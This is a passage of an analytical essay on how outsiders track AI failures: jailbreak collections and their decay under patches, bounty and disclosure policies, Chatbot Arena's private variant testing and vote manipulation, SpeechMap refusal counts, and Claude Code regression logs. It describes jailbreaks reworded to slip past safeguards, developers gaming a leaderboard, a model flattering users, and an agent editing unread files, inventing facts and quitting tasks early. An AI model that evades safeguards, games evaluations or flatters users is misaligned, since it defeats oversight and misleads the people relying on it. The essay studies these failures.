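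| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Answered without a jailbreak | With prompts from large groups | With prompts from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The first column shows that the model often answered some types of "forbidden" questions without a jailbreak. In March it answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak, and slightly fewer with one. Jailbreaks made much more difference to questions about illegal activity, where the answer rate rose from 5% to 52%.

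The study's abstract mentions a highly effective prompt that had "persisted online for over 240 days", but this only measures how long people had been sharing it. The table is better evidence of how long prompts kept working. It shows that the published prompts were nearly as effective in June as in March, so several months of publicity had done little to stop them, at least in this model.

By November the old jailbreak prompts had mostly stopped working. The success rate was lower with them than without a jailbreak, and the model refused to do simple arithmetic when the researchers attached one. This suggests that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves, whatever the question. OpenAI could have learned the prompts from public collections, but it could also have found them in its own logs, so the safeguard can't be credited entirely to the collections.

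Modest rewording restored much of the prompts' effect despite the safeguard, and three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time. A patch can therefore stop a published prompt from working without fixing the weakness it exploits.

The popular prompts were only slightly more effective than the others on average. A developer who addressed only the most popular ones would have missed many that worked.

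### What changes over time

Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data to tell the two apart. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, treating its own classifications of the latest prompts as correct. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000. The method works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to recognise most of them. The researchers concluded that general-purpose jailbreaks, which people can reuse with any request, had evolved slowly enough in 2023 for the method to work.

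This is weaker evidence about real attacks than it appears. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are random draws by the imaginary novices and experts described above from just 76 JailbreakChat prompts, so the detector was mostly handling simulated changes in popularity. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not try to evade it.

Most of the other 900 came from the public release of Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues accepted only about a third of its 2,674 entries labelled as jailbreaks. The rest included role-play stories written for a single purpose, harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, and harmless prompts. But when Shen and colleagues had three people check a sample of 400 prompts, the checkers agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. Much of the disagreement between the two teams therefore probably comes from how they defined a jailbreak,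 because Piet and colleagues wanted only prompts that work with any request.

### Prompts that stay private

Some users keep their prompts out of public collections. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post prompts on public platforms, where developers might notice them. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The 23-day average excludes prompts that never left a private server, because they have no delay to measure.

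Shen and colleagues found their six servers through a public directory, so they would have missed closed groups that don't advertise, which may include the people with the most reason for secrecy.

Collections also provide little evidence of how often people use jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues searched WildChat, a set of real conversations with a public chatbot, and found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 prompts, or about one in 365. They checked by hand only the prompts that got a harmful answer from another model, so they probably missed failed attempts. Still, their figure is closer to a measure of exposure than any count of published prompts.

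### Bans, jobs and paid work

OpenAI gave jailbreakers a mixed message in 2023. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. But users who kept submitting prompts that broke its rules could be warned, suspended or banned. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that one reason for releasing the models was "democratized red teaming", where red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

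In *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (Albert, 2023), published on 30 June, Albert announced that he had begun working at Anthropic. He now leads the company's relations with developers, according to AI Engineer. JailbreakChat stopped adding prompts at about the time he joined Anthropic, but the job may not be the reason, since he had also just graduated and moved to another state.

The best-known collector since then uses the names Pliny the Prompter and Pliny the Liberator. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, about four hours after OpenAI announced the model, and that OpenAI later patched it. Pliny also does paid contract work testing models. A job or a contract can make good use of a collector's skill, but it also gives the collector a reason to keep some findings private.

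Academic researchers had less success getting a reply. Shen and colleagues reported their results to the developers of five of the six models they tested, including OpenAI. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, the academic group that developed the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

### Bounties and their conditions

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. OpenAI set up such a bounty, but on its page at Bugcrowd, a company that runs these programmes, it excluded jailbreaks because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directed people to a form where they could report jailbreaks without payment.

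OpenAI's main public programme for safety problems does not cover jailbreaks. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of other AI-specific failures, such as hidden text that makes an agent leak a user's data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI runs private campaigns for jailbreaks involving particular kinds of harm.

On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned one of these campaigns, on biological risks, into a permanent private programme. It pays $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that defeats an entire preset test. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement for the programme's predecessor covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

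Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has similar terms. As of May 2026, the company pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. It chooses the participants and gives them free access to a test version of the model. Participants may tell people that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic can publish whatever they submit.

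Participants in these programmes have formal access, so they are no longer outsiders in the way Albert was in early 2023. Their findings may well make the models safer, because the company learns of a weakness before many other people do. But the findings enter the public record only if the company agrees. As bounties grow, more of the best jailbreaks are likely to go unpublished.

Companies also run time-limited challenges. Willison describes a two-month exercise in which participants tried to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The published paper gives outsiders some idea of how the defence performed, although Anthropic chose the test and reported the results.

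### The case for publishing

Public prompts let outsiders check a developer's claims. Shen and colleagues needed both a collection of old prompts and access to several versions of GPT-3.5 to discover that OpenAI's safeguards barely improved between March and June 2023 and then improved sharply. The prompts also help developers, who incorporate known jailbreaks into their safety training, according to Piet and colleagues.

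0DIN (2026), which runs a jailbreak bounty and sells testing tools, reran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three of Anthropic's models. It found that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Claude Fable 5, where the test ended early. 0DIN has a commercial interest in finding that models still need testing, but its results also reflect well on Anthropic. The counts don't measure resistance to new jailbreaks, since a model can learn to refuse known prompts and still fail on others, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023.

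Publishing a jailbreak prompt may also pressure a company to act. Pliny's GPT-4o prompt is a plausible example, because OpenAI patched it after it appeared publicly on X. However, it is hard to know whether publicity sped up the patch without comparing it to a similar jailbreak that was reported privately.

### The case against

The main objection to publishing jailbreak prompts is that they give people an ability they could not have developed themselves. Piet and colleagues imagine a novice who only has to copy the prompt at the top of a list. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, told Metz that much of the activity in 2023 looked like playful hacking but could become less playful. The potential harm is greater now that models can help with serious cyberattacks and biology.

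Anthropic built this objection into a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale adds up four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. A public technique gets the full score for being easy to find, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its rating even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. But if the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other tools, its overall rating is zero however many people know about it.

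In the same document, Anthropic endorses the security profession's view that responsible public disclosure of software flaws does more good than harm. Its bounty terms are much stricter about jailbreaks. One defence of the difference is that a software patch usually fixes a particular flaw, whereas a reworded jailbreak may still work after a fix, so publishing even an old prompt can help attackers.

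That argument is less convincing when other companies' models have the same weakness. Shen and colleagues found that prompts written for ChatGPT often worked on models from Google and others. A confidential report to one company doesn't help the others unless someone passes it on.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge the effects of publication. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, Pliny claimed on X to have broken its safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on topics including explosives and cybersecurity. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5, and the screenshots could not settle the dispute.

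On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. 0DIN blames Pliny's viral post. In a statement Willison quotes, Anthropic gives a different cause: somebody had shown the government a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the government's report at Anthropic's request, without pay, and concluded that the model had simply been doing useful defensive work.

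If 0DIN is right, a public post led to the withdrawal of two models, but by Anthropic's account the cause was a private report that the public could not examine. In that case, more openness might have helped Anthropic, because other experts could have said sooner whether the finding was serious.

The government had lifted the restrictions by early July. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the affair had shown that the industry lacked a consistent way to assess jailbreaks, and that the company was developing the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic also opened a channel for security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

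### Safe harbours and flaw reports

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to make two promises to protect independent testers. The legal promise is not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts. Testers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't help much if an automated system closes their account.

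A malicious user can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, vet testers, or at least give suspended testers a fair appeal. Either measure would limit a company's power to exclude its critics. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic choose the participants in their bounties for biological jailbreaks.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposed a standard report for flaws that testers find. The report identifies the system and its version, describes the problem and explains how to reproduce it. Recording the version would avoid the main fault of JailbreakChat's votes, which combined results from before and after a patch. The paper also proposed that companies accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and that a central body pass each report to every developer whose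 system might have the same flaw.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI's public programme accepts reports of many flaws that are not conventional security bugs, and it may reward reports of others case by case if the flaws could directly harm users and have a clear fix. It excludes jailbreaks, the flaws that public collectors know best. Anthropic's severity scale could help companies compare reports, but it is a draft that so far covers only cyberattacks.

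Safe harbours for AI testing are also incomplete. The bug bounty platform HackerOne records separately whether a programme offers a general safe harbour and one for AI research. In May 2026, the listing for Anthropic's old vulnerability programme showed the general safe harbour but had a blank AI field (Anthropic, 2026). The programme had already closed to new reports, so the field may just never have been filled in. The general safe harbour was designed for people who look for flaws in software and websites, and a tester who wants to publish a jailbreak would need to know whether it covers that too.

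## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Chatbot Arena opened a few months after JailbreakChat and also depends on visitors' votes, but they vote on models instead of prompts. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. The site then reveals the models' names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls Chatbot Arena the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models.

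The voters are outsiders, but the site's operators have some formal access because AI developers let them test models before launch. Since 2025 the site has belonged to Arena, a company that sells evaluations and was called LMArena until January 2026.

### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a positive strength, π, and assumes that A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. This method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas a plain win rate would make a model that mostly met weak opponents look stronger than it is.

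The site converts these strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which only the difference between two scores matters. If A leads B by *d* points, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a lead of 35 points, 10^(−35/400) is about 0.82, and 1/(1 + 0.82) is about 0.55. The higher-ranked model should therefore win about 55% of the votes, excluding ties.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
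|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The method also predicts results for pairs of models that users have never compared directly. If model A is rated 100 points above model B, and B is rated 100 points above model C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that the mix of questions stays much the same, but it has changed.

Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when the questions change and a model drops out. Their simulation had four imaginary models and two kinds of task, with most of the early battles on the first kind and most of the later ones on the second. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind of task but only a 20% chance on the second. Retiring D before the change altered the final ranking, because B's early wins still counted and it never faced D on the new tasks.

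The site retires models often. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The simulation shows how retirements can distort a ranking, but not how much they have distorted the real one. In its reply to the paper, Arena promised to mark retired models explicitly.

### What a lost vote leaves out

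A vote doesn't record why the user preferred one answer to the other. The losing answer may have been dangerous, wrong, rude or just shorter.

Users can also vote for the worse answer. If a user asks for a court judgment to support a legal argument, one model may make up a convincing case while the other replies that it cannot find one. A user who doesn't look up the citation may well vote for the made-up case, and Arena will record a loss for the other model. Arena can adjust its scores statistically for the length and formatting of answers, but this doesn't correct for errors that voters miss.

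*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. This is plausible, but it rests largely on Singh and colleagues' findings about private testing and unequal data, which are not evidence about persuasion. The Llama 4 episode, described below, is better evidence for the claim.

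Little is known about who votes. The site had about a million visitors a month in April 2025. Singh and colleagues say its users lean towards software developers, who may pose a disproportionate number of puzzles and maths problems. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

The languages of the prompts are better documented. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian prompts rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A model's rank can therefore change because the users have changed, even if its answers are as good as before. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so the votes are little evidence of how well models handle long documents.

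### From a Berkeley project to a company

Chatbot Arena began in early 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reports that the researchers moved into a new firm, Arena Intelligence Inc., and promised to stay neutral. According to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*, the firm began in April 2025 and raised $100 million in its first funding round that May, and the name changed to Arena on 28 January 2026.

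Investors have since raised its valuation several times. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that the University of California's own investment arm was one of the two lead investors in the January round. By October the valuation was $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena's income comes from selling evaluations, and its voters are unpaid. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put its annualised revenue at $100 million in June, up from $30 million in January. SiliconANGLE describes the business as helping AI developers to benchmark their models, so Arena seems to earn money from companies that it also ranks. This doesn't show that a customer can buy a higher score, but Arena has a commercial reason to keep large developers happy.

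The AI Incident Database, by contrast, struggles to pay for hosting. Votes are much easier to sell than incident reports, because a developer can use them to choose between versions of a model and to advertise the winner.

Arena is also expanding beyond vote-based rankings. Alongside the October funding, it released an Alignment Index, intended to measure how AI deviates from human values in real-world use. The index is closer to a record of failures than Arena's main ranking is.

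### Private tests before a launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the site. They became suspicious when Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than its closed rivals. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why, and learned during the discussions that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model. The following month the site published a policy committing it to consistent sampling. Singh and colleagues believe their questions partly prompted the policy.

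They then collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025 to see which unreleased models were taking part. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could publish the score of its favourite variant and withhold the others.

Publishing only the highest score inflates it even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten variants that all deserve a score of 1,200. Each measured score is based on a limited number of votes, so it will differ from 1,200 by a random amount, with a standard deviation of, say, 10 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, so the developer can expect to publish about 1,215. With 27 variants, the highest score is on average about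 two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high.

More votes make the error smaller. For a model that wins about half of its battles, the error's standard deviation is roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, ignoring ties and any uncertainty about its opponents. After 3,000 votes that is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena estimates a similar excess, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

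Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, although their paper reports the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena fairly objected that the size of the gains is determined by the spread of the variants' scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model.

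Arena considers this a benefit because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". But a developer allowed only one attempt cannot find its best model this way, and may rank below a rival whose models are worse on average.

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two copies of a small Cohere model without telling the site that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score still gains four places from the noise.

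Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Their margins of error overlap too, so voters may not have preferred one version over the other.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena points out that it published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and says that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle. It argues that large companies submit more because they build more. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But according to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested a model privately before their experiments. Private testing could therefore be open to every developer and still mostly help those who knew how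 to use it.

### Who gets the data

Every battle sends a real user's question to two developers' models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%. A single model from either company took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small startup, took part in more than 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

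Arena also accused the paper of understating open models' share of the battles, reporting 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models that have downloadable weights but are otherwise less open. Together they make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The questions are useful for training because many of them recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. They also trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data taken from the site. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that users had submitted, the three versions beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4o. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%,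 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on the site's data did not make them better overall.

The paper's abstract presents the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of up to 112%. Arena objects that no human voted in this experiment, so the number cannot be applied to its leaderboard. The exact figure may not apply there, but some gain among real voters is likely, because Arena itself published ArenaHard and the test's results correlate at 98.6% with the human rankings.

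### What Arena agreed to change

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit private testing, for example to three variants per developer at a time. They also recommended that it retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose pairings that reduce uncertainty in the rankings, and list every model it removes.

Arena accepted some of this in what it called preliminary plans. It would state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, and it would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena did not offer to publish the private scores or to set a fixed limit on variants.

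A developer can get most of the inflation without triggering the provisional label. The best of ten equally good variants scores about 1.5 standard deviations too high, compared with about two for the best of 27. The 2,000 new votes may not remove the inflation either. If the site keeps 2,000 votes from before the release and adds 2,000 afterwards, the expected inflation falls only by half.

Still, Arena answered its critics point by point and committed to specific changes, which is more than most people who compile AI failures get from the companies they write about. Arena had an incentive to respond because a leaderboard that people distrust is hard to sell.

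### Llama 4 and the voters

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, three and a half weeks before the paper appeared. It advertised that a model called Maverick had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, which put the model in second place. Meta noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Users who downloaded Maverick noticed that it wrote quite differently from the version on Chatbot Arena, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis.

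Within days, the site's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and they published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. They also updated their rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

The users' complaints had a traceable effect, since they came before the new rules and the corrected ranking. But the correction only changed what people knew about Maverick and did not improve the downloadable model. The leaderboard had also helped create the problem, because Meta would have had little reason to build a version for the voters without the publicity of a high rank. Singh and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

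The episode also weakens Arena's defence that new votes soon correct the effects of private testing. New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but they would not have removed an advantage that came from voters' preference for a chatty style. OpenAI had a related problem later that month, when an update trained partly on users' ratings made ChatGPT flatter them.

Outsiders could discover the mismatch because anyone could download the model Meta released and compare it with the one on the leaderboard. This is harder with closed models. Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees the version on the leaderboard is the one a developer sells.

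### How few votes can change the ranking

Hiding the models' names should stop people from voting for a favourite company. But someone who can recognise a model from its answers can still vote for it every time it appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many votes such an attack would need.

The researchers tried to promote an old model, llama-13b, which ranked 129th on their simulated leaderboard with 2,443 votes. An attacker who always recognised the model needed 126 votes to raise it by one place and 1,246 to raise it by 50. With 90% accuracy, the number of votes needed to raise it by 50 places rose only to 1,383.

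An attacker can vote for the target model only in battles where it appears. If 129 models all appeared equally often, llama-13b would be in about one battle in 65, so collecting 1,246 votes for it would take around 80,000 battles. A site can try to detect and block somebody who does this. Promoting a model that appears in a third of all battles would take far fewer attempts, although it would probably also have more genuine votes to outweigh. The experiment used a simulated leaderboard, so it shows that manipulation is feasible but doesn't show that anyone has done it.

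A ranking can be fragile even when the votes are genuine. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), by researchers at MIT and IBM, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another.

In both votes, the version that had been in second place lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Upsets like these strongly affect scores in the Bradley-Terry method. If a model should beat an opponent 95% of the time, a single loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a single win raises it (0.95/0.05).

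The result depends on choosing the most influential votes to remove. Removing two at random would almost certainly change nothing, and the two leading models must have been nearly tied. The study also doesn't show that the two voters were wrong. It is good evidence that the difference between first and second place means little when the scores are this close, but not evidence against the ranking as a whole.

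### SpeechMap's count of refusals

SpeechMap measures models' refusals to help, which votes on Chatbot Arena don't isolate. A developer known as xlr8harder started it and runs it on donations. Unlike sites that retest one product every day, it covers most major models and usually tests each one when it comes out.

SpeechMap prompts models to help write contentious political and moral texts. Another language model labels each response as complete, evasive or a refusal, and the score is the percentage of complete responses. In April 2025, dev.ua reported that xAI's Grok 3 scored 96.2%, compared with an average of 71.3%, and that OpenAI's models had become less likely to comply over time. SpeechMap has since gathered 569,000 responses from 269 models. It publishes its code and data, so others can repeat the tests or relabel the responses.

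Small changes in a request can greatly change how often models comply. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports that models complied with 61% of requests to argue for traditional gender roles, but with 92.6% when the request reversed the genders. This finding is more specific than a lost vote because it includes both the request and the inconsistency.

But a refusal isn't necessarily a failure. According to AIM Research, xlr8harder concedes that many of the prompts are deliberately provocative, offensive or immoral. A developer might reasonably want its model to decline some of them, so a lower score may reflect the developer's choice.

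SpeechMap reports one clear response from a developer. xAI's grok-4-fast scored about 78% in its tests, well below the 90% or more that is usual for the company. SpeechMap says that someone from xAI asked for a retest after it published the results. xAI had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. The score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% for the version that reasons before answering, and from 77.9% to 97.9% for the other.

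The order of events and the size of the change make this stronger evidence of influence than most. But xAI already wanted its models to refuse less, so the results helped it pursue its own goal. In the same post, OpenAI ranked 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19 developers, and SpeechMap mentions no response from either.

The choice of judge introduces some uncertainty. SpeechMap first used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the answers, then switched to xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, which cut the average cost of judging a model from $9.91 to $0.66. Most of the judges it considered agreed with GPT-4o on just under 80% of a test sample that included many difficult cases. On the full data, SpeechMap found that the switch changed about 5% of the labels and moved the overall share of complete answers by less than 0.2 percentage points.

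Individual developers were affected more. Anthropic's score fell from 42.9 to 39.3. xAI's score moved by no more than a point, although a judge made by xAI might be expected to favour it. xAI had recently lost first place to the French developer Mistral, and one mode of its new Grok 4.20 had scored only 62.6%.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, got quite different results from its own comparison, which used more than 500 prompts and a review of companies' terms of service. It also ranked Grok first, but put OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 next, with Mistral below both. It tested one model from each company, whereas SpeechMap averages several months of releases, so both rankings could be accurate. Still, either could be misleading as a general measure of openness.

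SpeechMap also retested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when it returned from suspension on 1 July 2026. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a post drafted with help from Fable 5, attributes the suspension to a report by Amazon researchers about a way around the model's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic had added stricter filters during private talks with the government. The early results differed from those of the previous test on only a small fraction of prompts.

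The post argues that tests of this kind can't detect the more important change. If Fable 5 declines to answer a biology question, the refusal looks the same whether the government demanded the filter or Anthropic chose it alone. SpeechMap therefore asks companies to explain each refusal and publish refusal rates by topic, and wants any government demands made public too.

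## Claude Code in spring 2026: users' logs against the developer's tests

SpeechMap has to write its own prompts to find out how a model behaves, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already have evidence in the session files from their daily work, which are stored on their machines. In spring 2026, some of them used these files to argue that the product had suffered a regression (a fall in quality after a change).

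Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, posted the best-known analysis on 2 April as a public bug report in Claude Code's GitHub repository. Laurenzo's team writes software that prepares AI models to run on particular chips. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the 2 April date, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, from about 7 April, puts the post in the previous week.

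The analysis covers 6,852 sessions from 30 January to 1 April and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command). The logs apparently came from one person. Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on the same software, put a copy of the analysis online. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) explains that Claude wrote the analysis from "my extensive data".

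### What the logs showed

A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it. The analysis therefore counted how many files Claude read for each edit it made.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
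| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Editing unread files did visible damage. Claude sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it, for example.

Vanik also wrote a script that made Claude continue whenever it tried to end a task with a phrase such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But according to the analysis itself, nobody had needed the script earlier, so it may simply not have been running before then.

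Laurenzo's explanation was that Claude had begun to reason less before acting. Claude writes out its reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, and the session files included this text until it began to disappear on 5 March. By 12 March it was gone. Each block of reasoning still came with a signature, a string of characters whose length closely tracked the length of the text (correlation 0.971 in 7,146 blocks that had both). The analysis used the signatures to estimate how much Claude was reasoning. By this measure, a typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March.

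The analysis also claimed that the decline in quality coincided with the dates when Anthropic hid the reasoning text, but its own estimates fit this poorly. A typical block was about 560 characters long just before the text was hidden and about 600 afterwards, so Claude's reasoning had already become shorter by then.

Users also suspected that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. The estimates were lowest at 5pm and 7pm Pacific time, but after 8 March they were lower on average in the evening and at night than during working hours, the opposite of what many users had reported. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied any link to a shortage of computing power. Outsiders could not check this because they had no data on how busy the servers were.

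### Anthropic's first answer

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April, posting as bcherny. He called the disappearance of the text "a UI-only change" that affected the display but not the reasoning. When Claude analysed the logs, it might have mistaken the missing text for a lack of reasoning. That is a fair objection to the claim about hidden text, but it doesn't explain the signature estimates or the fall in files read per edit, since neither depends on the text.

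Cherny acknowledged two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting from high to medium and told users in a dialog box. Cherny described medium as the best trade-off for most people and offered to test a high default for business customers.

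Some users answered that they had already been using high effort. According to vibecodehq, Laurenzo had tried various effort settings without success. Another user sent Anthropic the identifiers of five sessions, and Cherny later confirmed in a comment, using the company's data, that every request had used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching off the feature that lets the model decide how long to think. One user reported a huge improvement, and another got results as poor as before.

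Cherny could simply look up the effort setting, which users could have argued about for weeks. Even with formal access, though, Cherny didn't know everything. According to vibecodehq, Cherny confirmed not knowing of any internal changes that might have caused the regression. But on 6 April, a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning had been live for eleven days.

### Three changes and their dates

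On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company said its API, which other firms' programs use to access Claude, was unaffected.

| Change | Began | Reversed | Overlap with the analysed logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Last four weeks |
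| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Last week |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | None |

The bug came from a change meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Claude normally keeps its reasoning from earlier turns so that it can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude lost the reasoning for that task too. Anthropic believes the bug also made some customers reach their usage limits sooner, because its servers could no longer reuse their stored copy of the conversation.

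This account supports Laurenzo's main complaint, that Claude Code had become worse by March, and part of the explanation. Anthropic had reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, and a bug discarded some of the reasoning during the last week of the logs. Users interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls between 24 March and 1 April, nearly twice the rate of the preceding weeks. This increase is consistent with the bug, although the analysis attributed it to a single long decline and did not identify a new fault at that point.

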